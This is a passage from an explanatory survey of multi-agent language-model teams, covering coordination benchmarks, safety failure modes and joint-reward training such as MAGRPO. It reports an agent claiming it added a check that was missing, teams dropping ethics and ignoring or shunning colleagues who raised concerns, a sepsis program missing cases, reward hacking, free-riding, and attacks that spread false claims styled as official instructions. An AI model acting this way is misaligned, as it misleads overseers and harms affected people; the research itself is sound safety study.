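To find out why coordination broke down, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

In 42% of the runs, the cause was expectation, meaning that one agent had clearly said what it was doing but the other acted as if it had not. For example, two agents described in detail their plans for a shared set of filters, but one then wrote its code as though the other's would not exist.

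Commitment failures accounted for 32%. In one of these runs, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code and its partner had no way to find out in time.

The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as an agent asking which of two approaches its partner preferred and never getting an answer. With only 50 runs, the ranking of the three causes is uncertain.

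Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which a clear warning did not prevent a failure. One agent told its partner that copying its code for recognising a type of identifier would create a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that code. Its copy left out the curly braces around the identifier, the merge kept this faulty version, and the tests failed. Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, had expected agents that speak fluent English to coordinate more closely, but their fluency often hid the failures.

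Khatua and colleagues suspect that ordinary training is partly to blame, because it teaches models to be wary of claims they cannot verify. An agent in a separate workspace has to rely on its partner's reports. The experiment did not test this hypothesis.

Some successful pairs coordinated well by confirming a division of roles, assigning each other exact blocks of lines, or offering a partner a choice between two fully specified options. Such behaviour was rare, but because it already occurs, reinforcement learning could make it more common, using the hidden tests on the merged code as a joint reward. The researchers expect such training to help.

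### Results with models from 2026

The gap has narrowed a great deal for some teams and hardly at all for others. The most encouraging results come from GPT-5.5, which the benchmark's maintainers ran on all 652 tasks. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, give the totals:

| GPT-5.5 arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One agent | 362 (55.5%) |
| Two equal agents with a shared Git repository | 329 (50.5%) |
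| Team with a lead agent | 403 (61.8%) |

The equal pair lost 5 percentage points (a 9% relative drop), compared with 20 points (42%) for GPT-5. The newer model is only part of the explanation, because a shared repository also lets agents fetch each other's code, which the GPT-5 agents could not do.

Sharing code also introduced a new kind of failure. Some agents copied from each other until both patches contained the same feature and the other feature was lost (CooperBench, 2026). In the team with a lead, the lead combined the members' work and resolved most of the conflicts. But 87% of that team's remaining failures were broken patches, often because the lead had only partly integrated the work.

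Claude Opus 4.6 shows much less progress. On 47 of the tasks, one agent solved 26, while a pair of equal agents still solved only half as many, 13. Du and colleagues also tested their own system, Relic, in which agents propose rules for working together and software enforces the rules they adopt. With the same model, a Relic pair solved 28, far more than the ordinary pair, but its lead of two tasks over the single agent could easily be chance.

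Du and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark. In 183 of the 652 tasks, the tests required something the descriptions did not specify, or the two features' requirements conflicted. For example, in nine tasks the description named an option `compress` but the test used `compression`. Without the 183 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.3% alone, 59.1% as an equal pair and 74.4% with a lead. The faults had lowered scores in all three setups, but they do not explain why equal pairs do worse than a single agent.

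*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results on a harder test. In its scenario, two developers, unaware of each other, each send an agent to change the same code. In complementary tasks, the two changes have to share an interface, such as a function that one agent writes and the other calls. In contradictory tasks, the obvious solutions to the two requests are incompatible, but a different design can satisfy both. The researchers kept a contradictory task only if merging two individually correct solutions failed. CooperBench has no such filter, so scores on the two tests are not comparable.

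They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with free messaging | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, with messages at checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |
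| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |

When the unaware agents worked at the same time, they scored 46 points lower on contradictory tasks and 29 points lower on complementary ones, relative drops of 74% and 34%. Exchanging messages recovered little of the loss on the contradictory tasks. Showing both agents both requests recovered most of it, which suggests that they mainly lacked usable information about what the other was building. However, this used 2.7 times as many price-weighted tokens as a single agent on the contradictory tasks.

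The messages were better than in the CooperBench runs. Agents usually discussed the right subject, the code they shared, but they often read messages too late or failed to carry out a design they had agreed on. Even an agreed design could fail because the agents named a variable differently or each left the merging to the other.

Taking turns worked much better than working separately and used about as many tokens. The second agent could see the first one's finished code and build on it. Six combinations of open-weight models and agent software showed the same pattern on contradictory tasks, averaging 60% with one agent, 19% with two unaware agents and 60% with two agents taking turns. However, agents have to wait for their turn, which becomes impractical when hundreds of them work on the same code.

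When Mediratta and colleagues let the second agent see the history of earlier edits as well as the current code, the share of hand-offs in which one agent overwrote the other's work rose from 15% to 30%. The second agent often treated the first agent's edits as failed attempts at its own request.

These results weaken the case that coordination must come from training. A lead agent and a fixed order of work both helped without changing the models' weights. Training looks more useful where agents have to work at the same time and nobody can see all the requests in advance.

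### Which tasks suit a team

Building two overlapping features is an unfavourable case for teamwork. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of cases. It compares single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

Teams gained most on financial analysis, where agents can investigate different parts of a question separately, and a team with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, teams whose agents exchanged messages as equals scored 9.2% higher. On a planning task set in a game, where each step depends on the ones before it, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Single agents also tended to do better on work that needs many different tools.

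All these percentages are relative, so a 70% loss would take a success rate of 50% down to 15%. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the range of 39% to 70% applies only to the planning task. Khatua and colleagues present the same range as a general result for agent teams and credit it to a different paper.

The equal token budgets explain part of the loss, because tokens that a team uses for messages are not available for the task. A team with a larger budget might lose less. Mistakes also spread more easily when nobody checks them. Kim and colleagues measured error amplification of 17.2 times in teams of independent agents and 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator.

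Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of tasks, but the GPT-5.5 team with a lead beat a single agent that already solved 55.5%. The two findings may still be compatible, because the team may have done better partly by using more computation. CooperBench has no token counts for its GPT-5.5 runs that could rule this out.

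## How individually safe agents can form an unsafe team

The coding pairs in CooperBench lost features, but agents that work together can also cause harm that none of them would cause alone. In July 2025, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute argued in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six ways a team can fail even when one organisation controls all its agents. Their examples are invented because they had not yet seen a spectacular public failure of a deployed team.

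*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that individually safe agents can form an unsafe team. It defines an agent as safe if it never requests a dangerous program, whatever its input. The proof constructs two numbered series of agents, α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …, in which every agent is safe on its own. The pair αᵢ and βⱼ is unsafe exactly when i = j, so tests of single agents can't reveal which pairs are dangerous. The proof does not show how common unsafe pairs are.

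### Errors that spread

Language models have uneven abilities, and an agent that analyses a market well may still misread a simple chart. In one invented example, a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent reschedules the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure.

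Suppose five agents work in sequence, each gets its step right 95% of the time, and any unrepaired mistake spoils the result. Without checks, the team succeeds 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. If a check after each step repairs half of the mistakes, each step is 97.5% reliable and the team succeeds 88% of the time. To test for cascading errors, Reid and colleagues suggest planting a number misread from a chart in a simulation, adding up the resulting costs and timing how long a manager takes to trace them to the chart.

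Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six frameworks by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and counting how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the frameworks, every agent did, even in teams with a reviewer. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error planted in that agent spread to the whole team, but an error planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one and 15.9% in the other.

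Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model of contagion. Let β be the probability that a claim in one agent's message leads a reader to rely on it, and δ the rate at which agents drop the claim again. While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

βρ(A) > δ,

where the matrix A records which agents read which others, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue in absolute size, reflects how closely they are connected. If each of n agents reads all the others, ρ(A) = n − 1. For groups of this kind, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so even two agents would exceed the threshold. The rule is less useful for a strict one-way chain, where ρ(A) is zero although an error can still travel to the end.

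The researchers also sent false claims as ordinary messages, as an attacker might. Plainly stated claims rarely reached the final product, but the same claims written in the tone of an official instruction reached it in 85% to 100% of tasks in five of the six frameworks. Having each agent review its own messages stopped fewer than 20% of these disguised claims. A strict filter that checked every claim and blocked false ones kept at least 76% of final products clean in every test. When the filter could not block claims, 3.1% of final products were clean.

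*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six workflows with three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several documents. A false statement given to one agent lowered the accuracy of the final answer by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same statement given to every agent lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

The two studies are compatible. Xie and colleagues planted the claim where the rest of the team would read it and counted the agents that relied on it, whereas Yu and colleagues measured final answers. Communication can also filter out errors. Kim and colleagues measured error amplification of 7.8 times in teams whose agents exchanged messages as equals, less than half the figure for agents that worked independently. But discussion helps much less when every agent starts with the same mistake.

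### Shared blind spots

Agents built on the same model often share the same mistakes from the start, a failure mode that Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. In their example, five agents fine-tuned from one base model check payments for fraud. A new scheme fools the base model, so all five approve the payments, and their agreement makes the system look confident. One could test for this by giving every agent the same unfamiliar frauds and measuring how similar their answers are.

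The damage is easy to calculate for three reviewers who each err 10% of the time and decide by majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If three reviewers each err on 10% of cases, and always on the same ones, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. If half of each reviewer's errors fall on cases that all three get wrong and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time.

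Models from different companies also share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models in the vote probably explain part of that shortfall. More accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

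### Giving way to a majority

Agents with different starting views can still converge on a mistake through discussion. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias and link it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily. In their example, one agent on a panel of strategists pushes for a social-media campaign. The others elaborate on its idea and never properly consider trade shows or business partnerships. Researchers can test for this by showing an agent made-up answers attributed to its peers and counting how often it abandons its own correct answer.

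*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) studied debates on logic problems. Agents that started in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they used. Agents facing a wrong majority corrected themselves much less reliably, and their success differed clearly between models. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites evidence that weak models correct a mistaken position in a debate only 3.6% of the time, and that debating agents are no more accurate than agents that answer separately if the same method combines their answers.

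An agent can give in to its peers while still internally representing its original view. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), an agent completed a factual statement alone, and then scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. The model's internal activations showed that agents that yielded still represented their original premise. A unanimous vote can therefore overstate how much the agents agree, and a record of the discussion would not show this.

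### Messages and assumptions

Two more of the six failure modes resemble the coordination failures in MAST and CooperBench. In a communication failure, agents attach different meanings to the same words. Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut in which an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A public-relations agent takes this to mean the problem is over and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges, and the substation fails again. This is the same kind of mistake as the disagreement over date formats in the spreadsheet project, but here it harms the public because the team controls a power grid. In testing, a separate model could search the agents' messages for ambiguous terms and count how often the recipient asks for clarification.

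Deficient theory of mind means an agent misjudges what its teammates know or will do. For example, suppose a shop's sales agent predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles. The inventory agent orders a large stock without anticipating that the pricing agent will raise prices by 250% at the same time, and the consoles don't sell. One way to test for this is to ask each agent to predict its teammates' next actions and compare the predictions with what the teammates do.

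### Conflicting goals within a team

The last failure mode, mixed motive dynamics, can occur even if every agent understands the others perfectly. For example, one agent in a shop must keep products in stock, and another must limit the money tied up in inventory. When the second agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents can meet their own targets while the shop loses its bulk discounts. In a long simulation, each agent would score well while profit fell.

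Economists study such conflicts with public-goods games. Suppose four agents have 10 tokens each. Any tokens they put in a common pot double, and all four share the pot equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 20 tokens. If one agent keeps its tokens and the others contribute everything, it ends up with 25 and the others with 15. If nobody contributes, each is left with 10. An agent gets back only half a token for each token it contributes, so each does best by free-riding, whatever the others do.

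Agents that share a resource can also destroy it permanently. In the resource game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), the resource is lost for good if everyone takes too much in a single round. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of five agents shared resources such as a fishery and discussed their use each month. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most of these groups failed to preserve the resource, and describes similar self-defeating overuse of a shared energy supply.

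More reasoning does not reliably improve cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in public-goods games, and *Draining the Energy Commons* cites evidence that capable models can fail to coordinate even when doing so would not disadvantage them. Reid and colleagues caution that agents may behave differently in real work than in such simplified games.

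### Safety goals that nobody owns

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that give the same task to one agent and to a team running on the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. In ten, agents wrote consulting proposals for situations modelled on US federal enforcement cases, such as a bank that wants to increase its profits from loans. The other two were software tasks.

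With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, human annotators who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only 22% of the gap in the automated scores. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to leave ethics out. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing those agents.

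The gap depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks but stayed at 0.14 on a news recommender. The researchers found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. They compared one coding agent with a team of a manager and eight coders. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which would cost at least

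(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task therefore does not reliably predict how safe a team will be on another.

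Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent treats a problem as someone else's. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of the gap. This is a correlation, and the link was weaker for the news recommender.

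Group chats and peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, meaning a coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file.

### What a joint reward could change

None of these experiments trained agents on a joint reward. The table and arguments below are inferences based on how each failure arises and on the assumption that the reward counts only task success.

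| Failure | Likely effect of the joint reward |
|---|---|
| Conflicting goals within the team | Reduces it |
| Misunderstood messages and wrong assumptions about teammates | Reduces them if they make the task fail |
| Spreading errors | Reduces them if they are common enough in training |
| Giving way to a wrong majority | Reduces it if dissent can change the result |
| Shared blind spots | Mostly leaves them alone |
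| Safety goals outside the task score | Leaves them neglected or makes the neglect worse |

The case for a joint reward is strongest where agents' goals conflict. In the public-goods game, the four agents earn 80 tokens together if all contribute and 70 if one keeps its tokens. If each agent's reward is the team's total, an agent that keeps its tokens lowers its own reward. A reward based on the shop's profit would similarly give the inventory and cash-flow agents a reason to stop working against each other. But a joint reward covers only the team's own interests, so if two teams fish the same lake, training each on its own catch could make both better at depleting the fish.

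Errors between agents are harder to train against because they may be rare. Suppose each attempt contains one important message, and 1% of these messages are wrong. Then about 96% of groups of four attempts contain no wrong message (0.99⁴), and these groups provide no evidence for GRPO that checking is worthwhile. If the reward also penalises time or token use, training could teach the agents to stop checking. Developers could plant errors and malicious instructions in the training tasks, though the agents might learn to spot only the kinds that were planted.

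Conformity may respond better to training. If agents that give in to the group still represent the right answer internally, training could reinforce the attempts in which they defend it. This requires scoring attempts against the correct answer, because rewarding agreement would make conformity worse.

When agents share blind spots, a joint reward can fail to reinforce an improvement by one of them. Suppose three reviewers make the same errors and decide by majority vote. If one learns to catch a fault that the others miss, it loses the vote two to one and the team's reward does not change. A local reward for each reviewer's correct reviews would reinforce the improvement immediately. But if the scorer runs on the same model as the reviewers, it may share their blind spot and reward their mistakes.

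A reward for task success could do the most harm where safety conflicts with the task. In the consulting experiment, a joint reward for business value would penalise a team whose members refused or raised objections, so training would tend to reduce objections. In the sepsis task, a reward for low cost alone would favour discharging everyone, at $500 per patient, which would miss all 28 cases.

Developers can add safety to the reward, as WaltzRL does when it trains two agents together to give safe and useful answers. In the sepsis task, they could charge the team L dollars for each missed case. Treating a patient costs $3,500 more than discharging one, so for a patient with probability p of having sepsis, treatment pays off if

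p × L > $3,500.

The best program treats patients whose risk of sepsis is above 50% if L is $7,000, or above 3.5% if L is $100,000. The developers have to choose L, and the agents may still find ways to raise the score without making patients safer.

A shared reward that penalizes missed cases would give every coder an incentive to make the whole program safe, which a reward for its own module would not. This could counter diffusion of responsibility. However, with nine agents sharing one reward, credit assignment (working out how much each agent contributed to the result) would be difficult. Appointing a safety lead avoids this problem because it needs no training.

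## Two small models trained on one joint reward

In an early test of training on a joint reward, Liu and colleagues trained pairs of small language models to write text or code together. They presented the work at AAAI-26, an artificial-intelligence conference. Their algorithm, Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization (MAGRPO), extends GRPO from one model to several. Among the methods Zhang surveyed, their method is the earliest to treat teamwork between language models systematically as cooperative reinforcement learning and to include an algorithm designed for it.

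Liu and colleagues use a small game to show that local rewards can mislead agents even when they add up to the team's total. Each agent picks option 1 or option 2. The team earns 10 if both pick option 1, 7 if they pick differently, and nothing if both pick option 2. Suppose a developer splits these earnings so that each agent gets 5 if both pick option 1, but if they differ, the agent on option 2 gets 6 and its partner gets 1. An agent whose partner picks option 1 then does better by picking option 2. The pair tends to settle on different options, for a total of 7, or to choose at random and average 6. If each agent's reward is the team's full total, option 1 is better whatever the partner does. Some ways of splitting the earnings also lead to the total of 10, but the developer has to find one, which gets harder with more agents and longer tasks.

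### How MAGRPO works

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The training program draws a task and gives each agent its own prompt.
2. Each agent writes G responses. One response from each agent makes up a joint attempt, so there are G joint attempts.
3. A reward function scores each joint attempt as a whole.
4. The program subtracts the group's average return from the return of each attempt, which gives the attempt's advantage.
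5. The program updates every agent's model, using the same advantage for all of them.

The advantage of attempt k is

Aₖ = Rₖ − (1/G) Σⱼ Rⱼ,

where the return Rₖ is the sum of the joint rewards from the current turn to the end of the attempt. If the task has only one turn, the return is just the reward. Training then adjusts the weights θᵢ of agent i to increase

J(θᵢ) = E[(1/G) Σₖ Aₖ log πᵢ(aᵢₖ | hᵢₖ)],

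where πᵢ(aᵢₖ | hᵢₖ) is the probability that agent i gives response aᵢₖ after the history hᵢₖ.

Suppose a main agent has to write a program and a helper has to write a function for it to use. Four joint attempts earn rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0, so the mean is 0.5.

| Attempt | Main agent | Helper | Return | Advantage for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solves the whole problem alone | Writes an empty function | 1.0 | +0.5 |
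| 2 | Solves half the problem | Writes a useful function | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Solves half the problem | Writes a useful function | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Makes a syntax error | Writes a useful function | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The helper's function was empty in the best attempt, but training still reinforces it by +0.5. Training also makes the helper's useful function from attempt 4 less likely, although the main agent caused that failure. Such errors average out over many groups. But if the main agent can solve the task alone, useful and empty functions get the same joint reward, so training does not push the helper to contribute.

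MAGRPO has no critic and uses the group's average return instead of a critic's estimate. It also does not clip large updates or divide by the standard deviation, a step in standard GRPO that would turn the advantages of ±0.5 into ±1.41. The KL penalty normally keeps a model close to its original version, but Liu and colleagues set it to zero so that the agents could move further from their original behavior. However, their appendix lists a coefficient of 0.02 for the writing experiments, so those runs may have kept a weak penalty.

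### The writing experiments

Liu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on two writing tasks. In the first, called TLDR, both agents read a Reddit post, then one writes a short summary and the other writes a detailed one. In the second, the agents expand a scientific paper's abstract into an introduction. One covers the background and the other covers the methods. The agents work at the same time and cannot see each other's text.

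The comparison included a single Qwen3-4B model, which has roughly as many parameters as the pair, and three untrained pairs. One pair worked in parallel, one worked in sequence so that the second agent could read the first one's text, and one exchanged drafts once. The table gives the results on TLDR, with quality scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Method | Tokens per second | Seconds | Structure | Consistency | Coherence | Total return |
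|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 64.1 | 6.6 | 43.8 | 97.6 | 52.8 | 36.7 |
| Pair in parallel, untrained | 185.6 | 2.1 | 25.9 | 98.3 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| Pair in sequence, untrained | 98.7 | 4.3 | 33.5 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Pair with one discussion, untrained | 100.4 | 4.3 | 35.9 | 98.8 | 60.8 | 22.3 |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO | 202.3 | 2.1 | 98.7 | 97.1 | 78.5 | 94.5 |

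The trained pair was about three times as fast as the single model, mostly because two smaller models ran at once. The untrained parallel pair also finished in 2.1 seconds and produced 185.6 tokens per second, which accounts for 88% of the gain in speed. Training mainly raised the quality scores, taking the parallel pair's total from 23.2 to 94.5.

The gain was smaller on the introductions. The trained pair scored 93.1 in total, compared with 59.6 for the untrained parallel pair and 87.7 for the untrained pair working in sequence. Its main advantage over the sequential pair was speed, since it took 2.1 seconds instead of 4.3.

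### What the writing reward measures

The structure score depends on the two texts' relative length and vocabulary. On TLDR, the detailed summary earns full marks for length if it is 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the short one. It also needs at least twice as many different words. A length ratio below 1.1 or above 5 earns nothing and ends the evaluation.

The consistency score measures how many words the two texts share, leaving out common words such as "the". It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two texts combined. On TLDR, a similarity of 0.03 is enough for full marks. If the short summary has 20 different words, the detailed one has 40, and only two appear in both, the similarity is 2/58 = 0.034. This low threshold helps explain why even the untrained models scored over 97%.

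Coherence depends on transition words, such as "however" and "for example", which Liu and colleagues sort into 12 categories. The score on TLDR is

min(0.6 log(n + 1), 1),

where n is the number of categories that appear. With a natural logarithm, words from five categories earn full marks, whether or not the sentences follow from one another.

None of these measures compares the summaries with the Reddit post. Two paragraphs on an unrelated subject could score full marks if they had the right lengths and enough transition words. The results show that MAGRPO can teach two agents to meet a joint target without communicating, but not that the summaries became more accurate or more useful. Liu and colleagues describe the measures as simple approximations and acknowledge a risk of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. One partial safeguard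 is to make the reward depend on success at the task itself, as *DecArena* (2026) does to discourage agents from pursuing efficiency alone. For summaries, the reward could depend on a check against the post.

The comparison also favours the trained pair because none of the writing baselines was trained. The published prompts specify a "brief and focused" summary and a "detailed" one, but not the rewarded length ratio. The trained agents could learn it from thousands of scored attempts, while the untrained models could meet it only by chance. For the introductions, the ideal ratio is 1.0 to 1.3. Two copies of one model tend to write texts of similar length anyway, which Liu and colleagues note happens to suit the reward.

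*Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, added the missing control by training the single Qwen3-4B model with ordinary GRPO. The model's TLDR score rose from 30.3 to 91.7, almost matching the MAGRPO pair's 93.5. Most of the gain in quality therefore comes from training on this reward, with or without a team. The pair was still more than twice as fast, taking 1.8 seconds compared with the single model's 4.1.

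### The coding experiments

For coding, Liu and colleagues used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. A helper writes a function called `aux`, and a main agent writes the required function, which can call `aux`. The main agent is told that the helper exists but cannot see its code. A program then joins the two functions and tests the result.

The coding reward is closer to the real goal than the writing reward is. It depends first on whether both functions exist, then on whether the code is free of syntax errors, and then on the share of tests the code passes. If the code passes at least one test, the pair also earns a cooperation bonus when the main function calls the helper, and a larger bonus if the main function also adds substantial logic of its own.

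The experiments used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems. Some, such as finding the length of a string, are too simple to divide, and training on them can teach the main agent just to wrap the helper's function. So Liu and colleagues also built CoopHumanEval, which contains only problems that suit two agents. This time they included a trained single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Method | HumanEval tests passed (%) | CoopHumanEval tests passed (%) | Cooperation score on CoopHumanEval (%) | Seconds on CoopHumanEval |
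|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 | – | 1.4 |
| Single model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 | – | 1.4 |
| Pair in parallel, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 | 24.0 | 1.1 |
| Pair in sequence, untrained | 56.4 | 55.2 | 35.2 | 2.0 |
| Pair with one discussion, untrained | 41.2 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 2.8 |
| MAGRPO pair, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 1.5 |
| MAGRPO pair, two turns | 68.4 | 75.0 | 86.3 | 2.5 |

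The trained one-turn pair passed a larger share of tests than the untrained parallel pair, by 19 percentage points on HumanEval and 31 on CoopHumanEval, a set of problems chosen to suit teamwork. Compared with the trained single model, it scored 4 points lower on HumanEval and 4.5 points higher on CoopHumanEval. It was no faster than the single model because it wrote about three times as much code.

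The two-turn pair did best, but it received help that the single models did not. Between turns, the agents received error messages from a syntax checker and a test run. The appendix also describes edit suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model. When the agents revised their code without outside feedback, the second turn was hardly better than the first, so the feedback seems to account for much of the second turn's benefit.

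When every method got ten tries per problem, the two-turn pair and the untrained pair working in sequence both solved 87.5% of CoopHumanEval problems, so the two-turn pair no longer led. It still led on HumanEval, solving 90.3% of problems, compared with 83.9% for the untrained single model and 71.0% for the one-turn pair.

### How the coding agents divided the work

Liu and colleagues describe four patterns of cooperation in the trained pairs' code:

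- **Fallback:** the main agent calls the helper but writes its own solution in case the helper's code crashes.
- **Decorator:** the helper does the core work, and the main agent adds a detail. In a program that checks for palindromes, for example, the main agent handles empty text.
- **Coordinator:** the main agent divides the problem into parts. To swap upper and lower case in a text, it goes through the characters and calls the helper for each one.
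- **Strategy filter:** the helper decides which case applies. In one problem, it checks whether a number is prime, and the main agent returns one of two values accordingly.

The main agent usually chose the first two patterns, which Liu and colleagues call more conservative. The other two can be more efficient but fail more easily if the helper makes a mistake.

The paper's example of a fallback shows a limit of this caution. The program must return the larger of two values, or `None` if they are equal. The main agent's backup handles equal values correctly, but it runs only if the helper's code crashes. Given two equal integers, the helper returns the number without crashing, so the combined program gives the wrong answer. As with the CooperBench pair that disagreed about a default value, the agents' functions fitted together, but one agent relied on behaviour that the other had not provided.

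### Training with a critic

MAGRPO becomes expensive when a task has several turns. As Liu, Chen and colleagues describe it, the agents sample K joint responses at the first turn, then K more after each of those, and so on. With n agents and H turns, the number of responses is

nK(Kᴴ − 1) / (K − 1).

For two agents and K = 4, this gives 40 responses over two turns and 680 over four.

Liu, Chen and colleagues avoid this growth by training a critic to estimate how much reward the team will still earn. Their main method, CoLLM-CC, has one central critic that reads every agent's history. The advantage at turn t is

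δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ),

where V(hₜ) is the critic's estimate from the joint history hₜ and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the critic expects 0.5 before a turn. The team earns 0.2 in that turn, and the critic then expects another 0.6. With no discount, the advantage is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.3. The agents can therefore learn from each turn without sampling many versions of the rest of the task. They still all receive the same advantage, so an idle helper can still get credit for its partner's work. The agents do not need the critic after training.

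A second version, CoLLM-DC, gives each agent its own critic, which receives only that agent's history. The critic's estimates can become unreliable because the other agent keeps changing during training.

The researchers compared the methods on writing, coding and building in the video game Minecraft. In one Minecraft task, two agents place blocks to spell a word. In the other, they build a house while fighting off spiders. The building score is the overlap between the finished structure and the plan, divided by the total area or volume they cover together.

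| Method | TLDR score | Coding tests passed (%) | Word-building score | House-building score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, GRPO | 91.7 | 61.8 | 46.1 | 54.6 |
| Single model with a critic | 94.7 | 62.5 | 49.8 | 55.9 |
| Pair, MAGRPO | 93.5 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Pair, separate critics | 95.4 | 59.1 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Pair, central critic | 95.2 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 52.7 |

The central critic made little difference to the final scores on writing and coding. Its clearest gain over MAGRPO was on the word-building task, which has four turns. On coding, results stabilized after about 2,000 steps with the critic, compared with 5,000 for MAGRPO. But training with the critic took 11.1 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor instead of 4.5, because the critic is a language model that also needs training.

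The pairs' lead over the single models on coding is hard to interpret because the pairs had two turns with feedback, while the single models had one turn without it. The pairs' main agent was also a Qwen3 model, from a newer family than the single Qwen2.5-Coder model. The coding test had only 16 problems, and each Minecraft task had two test cases. On the Minecraft house task, a trained single model with one turn beat every pair, although the pairs had four turns.

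### Learning from comparisons

A joint reward is useful only if someone can write a good one. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two complete attempts by the team at the same task.

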